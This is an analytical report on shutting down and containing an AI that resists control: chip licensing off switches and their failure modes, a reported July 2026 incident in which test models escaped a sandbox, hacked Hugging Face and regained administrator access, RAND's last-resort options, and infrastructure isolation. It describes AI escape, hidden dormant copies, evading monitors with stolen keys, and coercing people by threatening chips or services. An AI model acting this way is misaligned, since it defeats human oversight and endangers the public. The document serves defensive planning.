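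The counter measures operations rather than hours, so an AI that expected to lose its licence could make its remaining allowance last longer by running slowly. The counter also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so even a momentary loss of power at the chip would erase the allowance. A data centre that restarted on its own generators could not use its chips without new licences. This would make the power switch much more useful, because staff would only have to interrupt the supply for a moment. However, chips would also stay locked after an ordinary blackout until somebody could reach the authoriser.

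Petrie designed the blocks to resist human attackers. The main adversary in the paper is a secret, billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and the design's more ambitious goal is to resist a government with physical access to them. An AI inside a working data centre, by contrast, can't edit circuits without human help, but it may not need to. Its owner is already requesting licences on its behalf, so it only has to make sure that the authoriser keeps granting them.

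### Firmware licences and guarantee processors

Petrie's blocks require new chips, but an earlier proposal by Petrie uses security features that chips already have. It puts the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the general approach *offline licensing*. A licence permits a certain amount of work, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count clock cycles, which are easy to track and roughly proportional to the computing done. Each licence names one chip and carries a number that increases with each new licence, so nobody can reuse it or use it on another chip.

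Intel already sells something similar called Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain chip functions. Ansari describes a version for AI chips in which performance falls to 1 percent of normal when the licence expires. That would ruin a training run, but 10,000 chips at 1 percent still do the work of 100 at full speed, which might be enough to keep an AI running. An off switch meant to shut down an AI therefore has to stop the chips completely.

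Firmware has only one check per chip, so an attacker who gets past it controls the whole chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to protect a single check better. The design puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world, and seals both in an enclosure that erases their secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The enclosure could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

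A guarantee processor can enforce more detailed rules than on or off, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The chip's owner or a quorum of governments could set these rules. The processor can also act as a dead-man's switch, blocking the chip if a regular firmware update doesn't arrive. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of the interval between updates. That is far too long to wait during a confrontation with an AI, but the interval is adjustable, and they also describe licences that expire.

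Ansari thinks the enclosure is easier to protect physically than thousands of blocks spread over a chip's surface, but points out that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor. The enclosure's big advantage is that it may not need a new chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early ones may have to compromise on security.

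### How ready the switches are

Barnett and colleagues rate a measure "High" if there are no technological hurdles to using it, and "Low" if it has no working prototype. Ansari's scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

| Measure | Barnett and colleagues | Ansari |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspending cloud customers | – | Currently deployable |
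| Controls at the data centre, including chip kill switches | High | – |
| Controls through software | Low | – |
| Off switches built into chips | Low | Requires R&D |
| Several parties must approve a training run | – | Speculative |

Chip kill switches appear under "High", while controls built into chips get "Low". This is probably because whoever runs a building can disable the chips inside it with ordinary equipment, whereas a mechanism in the chip has to work even when the person holding the chip is trying to defeat it.

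Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If the firms started in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Even then, the old chips would exist. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued, the chips in use at the start of the four years would provide only about 4 percent of the total computing power at the end. That might be enough for a government that wants to control the largest training runs. It is less reassuring against an AI that needs hardware to run on, because the old chips could still run any model they can run today. O'Gara and colleagues consider retrofits especially valuable for this reason. For the next several years, people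 who want to stop an AI on known hardware will mostly depend on breakers, cables and staff who can reach them.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes building off switches into them. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such switches create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company notes that its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. The main precedent it cites is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government scheme that offered strong encryption but gave the government a way to read the messages. Researchers soon found flaws that let people tamper with it.

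Nvidia has a commercial interest here, and the comparison with the Clipper Chip only partly fits. The Clipper Chip threatened people's privacy, but a simple licence check doesn't give anyone access to their data. The proposals are also aimed at high-end AI chips in data centres, so a hospital scanner wouldn't need a licence. O'Gara and colleagues say these high-end chips were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023.

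But Nvidia is right about the single point of failure. Petrie's 10,000 blocks are separate, but in the basic design they all accept any licence signed with the same key. If an AI captured the licensing system, this defence against denial would give it a new means of punishment, because it could threaten to stop every chip that needs a licence, including chips that hospitals and utilities rely on.

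In case one of the leverage calculation, a better switch cut the AI's leverage from 80 to 54. If the switch also let the AI threaten more harm, an increase in that harm, $K$, from 60 to 125 would cancel the entire reduction.

How easily could someone do this? Stealing a copy of the signing key wouldn't be enough. Petrie's blocks don't accept an "off" command, so a thief could issue unlimited licences but couldn't cancel anyone else's. That would let an AI keep running, which is bad enough, but it wouldn't let the AI hold other people's chips hostage. For that, it would have to keep the real authoriser from issuing licences, by destroying the keys, cutting communications or taking over the authoriser itself. A guarantee processor is more exposed, because someone who could sign its firmware updates could presumably send one that blocks the chip. (Petrie and colleagues do keep the fuses separate,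 so that nobody can trigger them remotely.)

Petrie suggests a defence against each of these:

- **Theft.** Require several independent parties to cooperate in issuing a licence, and use different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key unlocks 5 percent of the chips.
- **Destruction.** Keep encrypted backups of the keys in several places.
- **Lost communications.** Make licences last for days, and arrange other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or a courier with a storage device.

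These measures help, but they conflict with each other. If any $k$ of $n$ key holders can issue a licence, a thief has to capture $k$ of them, and someone who wants to block licences has to stop $n - k + 1$. The two numbers always add up to $n + 1$, so for a given number of holders, making theft harder makes blocking easier. With seven holders and a threshold of four, both attacks require four holders. With a threshold of six, theft requires six but blocking requires only two. Similarly, every backup makes a key harder to destroy but gives a thief another copy to steal. Longer licences also give an AI more time to run after people decide to stop it.

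Separate batch keys protect against a single theft only if one break-in can't reach them all. A licence that lasts for days doesn't help chips that have lost power, because their counters reset to zero.

Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of control by several parties, or settled what happens when one of them doesn't respond. Ansari also thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because many states won't accept that someone else can switch off their computers. Requiring a quorum doesn't help if the AI can deceive or coerce enough of the members. Petrie's paper leaves open how the authoriser should decide, and an AI that wants to stay on would concentrate on influencing that decision.

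### What if an AI can forge signatures?

One attack Petrie lists is breaking the signature algorithm, which would let an attacker produce valid licences without the key. That was a fairly remote worry in 2025. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods. They said there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a set of newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

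The announcement didn't name the vulnerable algorithms. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised assuming that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures.

If forgery became practical, 10,000 elliptic-curve blocks would be no safer than one, because the same method would work on all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, but fixing Petrie's blocks would require new chips, because their algorithm and public key are built into the silicon. The National Security Agency advises isolating and monitoring systems that nobody can fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. No one has manufactured these blocks yet, so there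 is still time to change the design.

Switching to a post-quantum signature is the obvious change, but not a guaranteed fix. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and that anyone can check that it recovers keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice. A licence forger would need to do the same. No production system uses HAWK.

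ML-DSA, a signature method among the adopted standards, has held up better. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in ML-DSA's mathematics over the long run, after a Claude model found a new approach to related problems. Outside experts who reviewed the work said it was very far from a practical attack, and one said it didn't improve on known attacks against the standards themselves.

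I think the larger problem is that an off switch in a chip is supposed to contain the kind of AI systems that are now discovering these weaknesses, and it might have to last five years or more. A misaligned AI that found a weakness would have every reason to keep it secret until it needed a licence.

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. Since the chip needs all of them, an attacker would have to break every method to forge an authorisation. Some blocks could use post-quantum signatures, and others could use AES-256, a cipher in which the chip and the authoriser share a secret key. (Anthropic's researchers also improved an attack on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one.) But losing any one kind of key would then stop the chip, which makes it easier to hold the chip hostage.

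Petrie also describes blocks that use no cryptography. Each one permanently stores 10,000 secret random bits, and the authoriser has a copy. The nonce picks out 50 positions, and a valid licence has to give the bits stored there. An AI can't defeat this by discovering new mathematics, because there is no mathematical problem to solve and it would have to know the bits or guess them.

Every licence reveals up to 50 bits of the secret to anyone who intercepts it, so these licences last a month instead of a day. Allowing for some restarts, Petrie assumes 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An eavesdropper who had recorded them all would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next request and would need about $2^{25}$, or 34 million, guesses to find the rest. If the block makes the attacker wait one second for each guess, this would take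 about a year.

These blocks are slow to stop a chip because their licences are monthly. On a mixed chip, the daily signature blocks would normally stop the chip first, and the monthly ones would matter only if someone had learned to forge signatures. The AI might then run for up to a month after people had decided to stop it. The authoriser must also store a copy of every secret. For a million chips with 1,000 such blocks each, the secrets would take up more than a terabyte, and an AI that stole the file could issue its own licences without guessing any secrets.

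## Containing copies on machines nobody has located

All the off switches described so far act on machines people know about. Once an AI may be running on hardware its developer doesn't control, nobody has a complete list of the machines running it, and $p$ depends on how many copies people can find or cut off.

Defenders who must find every escaped copy of an AI are in a similar position to an attacker facing Petrie's chip design, who has to beat thousands of separate checks. If they have a 99 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they will find all of ten copies 90 percent of the time, all of a hundred copies 37 percent of the time, and all of a thousand almost never. In practice, one clue might expose many copies at once, which would improve these odds. Defenders would still often miss some copies, so the first goal of most plans is containment, which means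 stopping an AI from spreading or acting even if copies survive.

### Three conditions for a simple shutdown

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that switching off an AI works when people recognise the danger in time, can reach the machines it runs on, and can stop it without creating a greater hazard. They think all three conditions will often hold for a model running on known infrastructure.

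Escaped copies break the second condition because stopping one copy doesn't stop the others unless they depend on it. That condition can also fail without copies, if people or other software have already acted on the AI's output. Automatic limits make the first condition easier to meet because they can halt a system at a warning sign, before anyone understands the problem. The third condition fails when people depend on the AI, as in the hospital example, or when the AI has set up harm in advance.

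In the leverage formula, the first two conditions determine $p$, and the third concerns the shutdown cost $S$ and the pre-planted part of the threat, $bK$.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had first left a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they looked for ways to cheat.

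According to OpenAI's technical report, the breach began on July 8, when models got onto the internet from the test environment, and the models compromised Hugging Face's systems on July 11–13. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company announced it on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, triggered by different activity by the models inside OpenAI's network. Investigators connected the two incidents the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on July 21.

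OpenAI therefore took 11 days to notice this breakout, and it had missed earlier chances. By OpenAI's account, its models had already reached the internet without permission in May, and an internal team saw some instances around that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that the models had taken over an internal service. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7, and models were back on the internet a day later.

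Both companies have since tried to speed up their responses. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI's staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. In the most serious cases, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a system that, like a dead-man's switch, would end a test if nobody answered the alert. Hugging Face now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

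This should have been an easy case, because the models were running on OpenAI's own machines and stopping a test put nobody at risk. Only the first of the three conditions was in doubt, but OpenAI still found it hard to be sure it had stopped everything. By July 23 it had reports that all work involving the prototype's model family had stopped, but it found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. The models had also read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the company's security monitoring tool. An AI that wanted to hide could try to use such access to keep the people looking for it from seeing its activity.

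In the incident, the models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI could still stop them by ending the tests in its own data centres, so the incident doesn't show that a model can survive outside them. The models were also trying to score well on the tests rather than to keep running. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

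The problem extends beyond one company's mistakes. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as models improve. One reason may be that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions.

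### Three classes of containment

People can contain an AI without finding it if they can take away what it runs on. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. It might survive in one region with only some of these.

Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes by how much of this infrastructure people shut down. The measures also depend on whether an AI is deliberately resisting control or people have lost control by accident, for example because many AI systems react to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene.

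| Class | If an AI is resisting | If it is an accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: at most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by national regulators |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down electricity and production | Shutdowns coordinated between countries |

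Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. If anyone tampers with a breaker, it should disconnect the system by default. Against an AI that resists, people would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is probably large, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a capable AI still depends on a few identifiable machines, and fast action would help most then. Later, Class 1 may fail because it depends on the AI needing infrastructure that the authorities can control, and an AI spread across home computers might not need it.

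Class 2 doesn't depend on that assumption, but cutting electricity over a wide area could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, people should use a class of containment only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would cause.

The leverage formula gives a similar rule. Suppose people would lose $D = 100$ if an AI stayed uncontrolled, and the AI has made no threats. Because it has copied itself, a targeted shutdown has only a 0.2 chance of working. That shutdown would also cause a loss of 10, so the expected loss is $80 + 10 = 90$. Shutting down the national grid would raise the chance of success to 0.7 but cause a loss of 80, for an expected loss of $30 + 80 = 110$. The targeted shutdown is therefore better, even though it will probably fail. If $D$ were 200, the expected losses would be 170 and 140, and shutting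 down the grid would be better.

An AI that hides well can gain leverage even when a drastic shutdown would stop it, because the shutdown itself would cause much of the harm that another AI might threaten as punishment. Backup power and food supplies reduce that harm, and Gruetzemacher thinks they would also make leaders more willing to order such a shutdown.

### Removing dormant copies

Containment can leave an AI's weights intact on machines that are switched off or disconnected. If people then restore power and networks, the AI may restart with nearly the same abilities. Gruetzemacher therefore puts a separate step, threat neutralization, after containment and before services are fully restored.

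This step is especially hard if the AI has prepared for it. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that stores pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when restrictions ease. The restarted AI would run very slowly, but it would have learned from its failed escape.

The July incident included a small example of the same problem. On July 19, a different OpenAI model found material that earlier models had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the service that staff had rebuilt two weeks earlier. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody had planned this.

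Computers could restart in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them. To be nearly certain of containing every copy, Gruetzemacher suggests replacing the networks and computers, or leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely, such as keeping consumer devices offline after electricity is restored. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage were already close to existential, since a surviving AI would probably stay quiet and everyone would be tempted to reconnect.

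Each extra week of checking adds to $S$. A dormant copy, or even a credible rumour of one, gives an AI leverage over people who have already contained it.

### RAND's three last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, considered how a government could respond to an AI that had already spread around the world. It assessed three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, none of which looked reliable.

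**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would create strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing sites may have similar protection.

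The electricity grid is probably more vulnerable than the data centres, so an electromagnetic pulse could do more harm to people than to the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the pulse for an attack and retaliate. If officials knew where the AI was, they could cut the power to that area instead.

**Global internet shutdown.** This would stop copies from coordinating and spreading, but the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

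- The companies that run the internet's backbone could stop announcing routes to their networks. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and many are abroad.
- Officials could shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
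- Crews could disconnect the physical links. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would find another route.

Even a partial internet shutdown might slow an AI's spread, because copying a terabyte of weights takes far more bandwidth than sending a message. But it would leave existing copies intact and disrupt finance, emergency services and industrial control systems, and responders would have to coordinate without the internet.

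Vermeer describes two specialised AI tools, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Developers could build a kill switch into the vermin to clear them up later, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. A hunter might need as much independence as its target, in which case people could lose control of it too. Its advantage is that it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on whatever machines it could find.

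Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them only to remove dormant copies, because the tools can't cut off infrastructure quickly.

Vermeer left out measures that need other countries' help, but thinks agreements made before a crisis could allow faster and less destructive responses. Those countries would want to know who was responsible. Correct attribution emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

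### What helps before an escape

Protecting weights, tracking chips and checking who rents cloud computers all work much better before an AI escapes.

*Weight security* keeps a model from getting out, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) urges governments to improve it. Once one copy is out, guarding the original achieves little, because the copy can produce more. A deliberately slow connection would delay an escape, though perhaps not for long enough. The 12-day delay in the earlier example is only a day longer than OpenAI took to notice the July breakout.

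Good records of outgoing traffic also help operators spot bluffs. If an AI claims to have copies elsewhere but the records show that only a few gigabytes left the building, operators can probably ignore the claim, as long as they are sure the AI couldn't have altered the records.

Chip tracking shows authorities where an AI could be running. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking new shipments, and want international tracking to start soon because delay makes it harder. A register begun after an escape would miss chips that had already changed hands. Expiring licences could stop even chips nobody can find, but only if the chips were built to require them.

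*Identity checks* by cloud companies could stop an AI from renting machines under an invented name, but they are less useful if it uses a real customer's account. In July, OpenAI's models used passwords and keys that other people had accidentally left public, so a check on the account holder would have found a real customer. After an escape, the checks can still block new rentals and help investigators trace old ones, but they don't affect machines that the AI has hacked or that a human accomplice owns.

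### How many machines people would have to find

The search is harder if an AI can run on little hardware. Leading developers don't usually publish the size of their models, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would take up about 500 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one server could hold a working copy. At eight bits per parameter, the model would need two servers.

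Suppose the world had 10 million such chips and authorities had located 99.9 percent of them. The remaining 10,000 would fill 1,250 servers, each able to run a copy. A register that accurate would be excellent for preventing large secret training runs, but an AI that only needed to survive would still have many servers to run on.

Smaller machines may also be enough for some capable models. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that four "Sparks", apparently Nvidia's desktop AI computers, can run GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. This is weak evidence, but four of these machines together have 512 gigabytes of memory, about as much as the trillion-parameter example needs. Barnett and colleagues hope that governments can leave consumer computers alone, but warn that this may change if advanced models spread or need less computing power. They give monitoring of consumer hardware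 their lowest readiness rating.

GLM-5.2 is also good enough for skilled security work. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack, and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Analysing an attack is easier than carrying one out, but before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought a downloadable model might have carried out this one.

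People have already copied downloadable models to machines that nobody tracks, so these models don't have to escape. If one turned out to be dangerous, it could truthfully tell its operators that switching it off would leave other copies running. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to limiting the release of such models, but doing so would not recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

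## Isolation, islanding, manual operation and redundancy in infrastructure

If people can't find every copy of an AI, they can still limit the harm a surviving copy could do. Its threats against electricity, water and similar services depend largely on *operational technology*, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Isolation, islanding, manual operation and redundancy all weaken those threats.

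| Measure | What it does | What it mainly reduces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | Cuts the data links between operational technology and all outside networks, while the equipment keeps running | Probability of harm |
| Islanding | Cuts the electrical links between part of a grid and the rest, so that part runs on its own generation | Extent |
| Manual fallback | Replaces computer control with people or simple local controls | Duration |
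| Redundancy | Supplies a second way to do the same job | Probability that a failure interrupts the service |

In the leverage formula, the punishment part is $qK$, the chance of the threatened harm times its size. Suppose that $N$ people lose a service for $T$ hours, and that each hour costs each of them $v$. Then

$$qK = q \cdot N \cdot T \cdot v$$

Halving the probability, the extent and the duration would leave an eighth of the original. Long outages are worse than this suggests because $v$ rises with time. For example, a hospital that copes with six hours without water may have to evacuate after two days. Shortening a long outage is therefore especially valuable.

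### Isolation and the CI Fortify guidance

The most detailed official advice on isolation comes from the CI Fortify programme (CI stands for critical infrastructure). In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, asked operators to make sure they could isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and could rebuild those systems completely. Its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), launched its own version on May 5, 2026. In July, CISA (2026) announced joint technical guidance with the Australians, the FBI and other partners.

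Heidi Hutchison of the Australian agency explained the three-month target in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. She said a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but not for three months. The target therefore forces companies to work out what they would do.

According to CISA, Cybersecurity Dive reports, operators should assume that telecommunications, internet, vendors and upstream suppliers will be unreliable, that attackers will already have some access to the operational technology, and that they may have to run alone "for weeks to months". CISA had hostile governments in mind, but the same assumptions apply to an AI that has spent months inside a utility's systems before it makes a threat.

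The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* guidance of July 2026 has six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service.
2. Identify critical customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and set a target for what they need, in megawatts or gallons per day.
3. Group systems by how critical they are and how much operators can trust them.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including vendors' remote access, cloud services, and radio and satellite links.
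5. Build the points at which staff can disconnect them.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The fifth step requires removing dependencies on office networks, which are easy to overlook. If a plant's control room checks passwords against a server in the head office, staff who cut the link to keep an intruder out may be unable to log in themselves. The agencies list similar problems with shared storage, backups, digital certificates and clocks. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* adds licensing servers, which operators may need to reach before they can restore a system. Expiring licences would create the same weakness in AI chips.

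The agencies distinguish physical separation from isolation. Separation means that vital systems share no active equipment, such as network switches, with anything else. Isolation is the ability to disconnect and keep operating, and physical isolation requires separation. Many companies instead use software settings to divide one physical network into several virtual ones, which the agencies accept only as an interim measure. An AI that controlled the switches could reverse those settings, but it couldn't plug in a cable to reconnect physically separate networks.

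Disconnecting everything at the first sign of trouble would be expensive, so the agencies recommend doing it in stages. Their example is a fictional electricity transmission company, which would:

1. block remote workers from the operational technology;
2. block remote access from its own offices;
3. cut all links between operational technology and other systems;
4. cut the less important links to neighbouring utilities;
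5. isolate the vital systems completely.

The company would decide in advance what triggers each stage. People planning to shut down a dangerous AI could go through the stages before giving the order, so that the AI had fewer ways to retaliate.

Some utilities are too spread out for full physical isolation. A company with its own fibre-optic cable can reserve part of it for vital systems, but others have to send commands over a telephone company's network. For them, the agencies recommend strong encryption from a dedicated device. The isolation then depends on the encryption, which is less reassuring now that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. Encryption also doesn't help if the telephone company's network goes down.

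Isolation has drawbacks even when it works. Isolated systems miss security updates, and outside experts can't see what is happening on them. Staff have to carry files in on USB drives, which can bring in malicious code. A *data diode*, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, can still let some readings out, though a badly installed one can disrupt the equipment.

Isolation also leaves an intruder in place. It mainly reduces $a$, the chance that an AI that survives a shutdown attempt carries out its threat, because the AI can no longer send commands to the equipment. It does little to reduce $b$, the chance of pre-planted harm, unless operators separated their systems before the AI got in. In case one of the leverage calculation, cutting $a$ from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers leverage from 80 to about 66. In case two, where more of the harm is pre-planted, the same cut lowers it only from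 82 to 76.

This is why the Australian agency's advice covers rebuilding as well as isolation. It warns that malicious code may act before systems are isolated or be triggered by the isolation, and it advises operators to keep spare equipment and tested offline backups.

Isolation also reveals part of the shutdown cost $S$. A utility that relies on an AI in another organisation's data centre loses access to it when the utility disconnects from outside networks. If the utility can work in isolation for three months, it can also work without that AI for that long.

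### Islanding and black start

An electricity grid has to generate almost exactly as much power as its customers use, from one second to the next. When generation falls short, the spinning generators make up the difference from their own rotational energy. They slow down, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz (cycles per second). At first, it changes at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0 (G - W)}{2E}$$

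where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $G$ is generation, $W$ is demand and $E$ is the energy stored in the rotating machines.

Suppose a town disconnects from a 60-hertz grid with 80 megawatts of generation, 100 megawatts of demand and 400 megawatt-seconds of stored energy. The 20-megawatt shortfall makes the frequency fall at $60 \times 20 / 800 = 1.5$ hertz per second, so it reaches 59.5 hertz in a third of a second. On a grid with a thousand times as much stored energy, the same shortfall would lower the frequency a thousandth as fast. An islanded town therefore needs automatic relays that disconnect some customers almost immediately, and generators that adjust quickly to the remaining demand.

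The island also has to maintain its voltage. Motors and transformers need *reactive power*, which flows back and forth to sustain their magnetic fields and travels poorly over long distances, so the island needs its own source. Solar panels and batteries may not help, because they connect through electronics called inverters, most of which follow the grid's voltage and stop when it disappears. Small generators usually have to switch off when an unplanned island forms, partly to protect repair crews. A town with plenty of solar panels may therefore lose power along with the rest of the grid, unless it has inverters that can set the voltage and frequency themselves.

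Short circuits can also be harder to detect on an island. On a large grid, a short circuit draws a very high current, and protective relays respond by opening the nearest breakers. An island's generators may supply much less current, so relays with their usual settings could miss the fault. Engineers therefore have to prepare a second group of settings for the island. An AI that could alter either group might make the island fail as soon as it formed, so staff need trusted copies of both offline.

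To reconnect an island to the main grid, operators first match its frequency, voltage and phase (the timing of its cycles) to the grid's, then close the breaker. If they close it when the island and the grid are badly out of step, the sudden force can wreck a generator. A relay normally prevents the breaker from closing until the two match.

Islanding reduces the extent of an outage. If a region of a million people loses power but one island keeps 100,000 supplied, $N$ falls by a tenth. The harm may fall by much more if the island includes the hospitals and waterworks. Electricity companies can choose which customers to supply in an emergency, but water systems aren't designed for that, as CISA's acting director pointed out when launching CI Fortify.

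An islanded grid can run only as long as it has fuel, and a gas-fired plant may depend on pipeline compressors that need electricity from outside the island. Islanding also doesn't keep an AI out, because the island's controllers may still be connected to outside networks. It can even help the AI, since a data centre with its own turbines could keep it running without the main grid.

If the whole grid fails, operators must restart it without outside power, which is called a *black start*. Most large power stations can't start alone because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity. Operators begin with a few units that can, such as hydroelectric plants, batteries or gas turbines with diesel starters. They use these to energise a line to a larger station and start it. Then they alternate between starting generators and reconnecting customers, forming several islands that they later join.

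Operators have to restore power in small steps. A long line with little load raises the voltage. Customers who have been without power for hours draw more than usual when it returns, because all their refrigerators and heaters switch on together. Reconnecting too many customers at once can black out the grid again. Meanwhile, the batteries that run breakers and communications at substations often drain within hours, so the restart gets harder the longer it takes.

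A practised black start shortens an outage, but only if the AI can't interfere with it. Operators would need to isolate the control systems first and keep switched off any computers that might hold dormant copies of the AI.

### What manual operation requires

Water plants can often run without their central computers if someone has prepared them to. Many pumps have a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto". Trygar (2022), in *Back to Basics*, a training session for Florida utilities, says the "hand" position should connect to the pump's relay without passing through the programmable controller. Otherwise, the switch will fail along with the controller.

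Staff also need instruments that work without the network. A pressure gauge at the bottom of a tank shows how full the tank is. Each pound per square inch corresponds to 2.31 feet of water, so a reading of 40 means about 92 feet. Float switches can start and stop pumps as the level changes. Trygar recommends testing such backups at least twice a year, and recording pump speeds, valve positions and chemical doses on paper while the plant is working well. Instructions should have pictures and be simple enough for a new employee working alone to follow.

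Trygar describes two real utilities under false names. At "X-Ray", lightning destroyed the control system while the newest operator was alone on shift. The operator followed printed instructions and kept the water flowing safely. At "Zulu City", a wastewater plant, a circuit board failed at about 5 p.m. The equipment stopped, but the screens froze on a display of normal operation. Two operators skipped their rounds, and nobody noticed until a trainee arrived at 6 a.m. and asked why the plant was so quiet and smelled so bad. The plant took more than three days to recover. Neither outcome depended on advanced technology, though two anecdotes aren't enough to establish how often preparation works.

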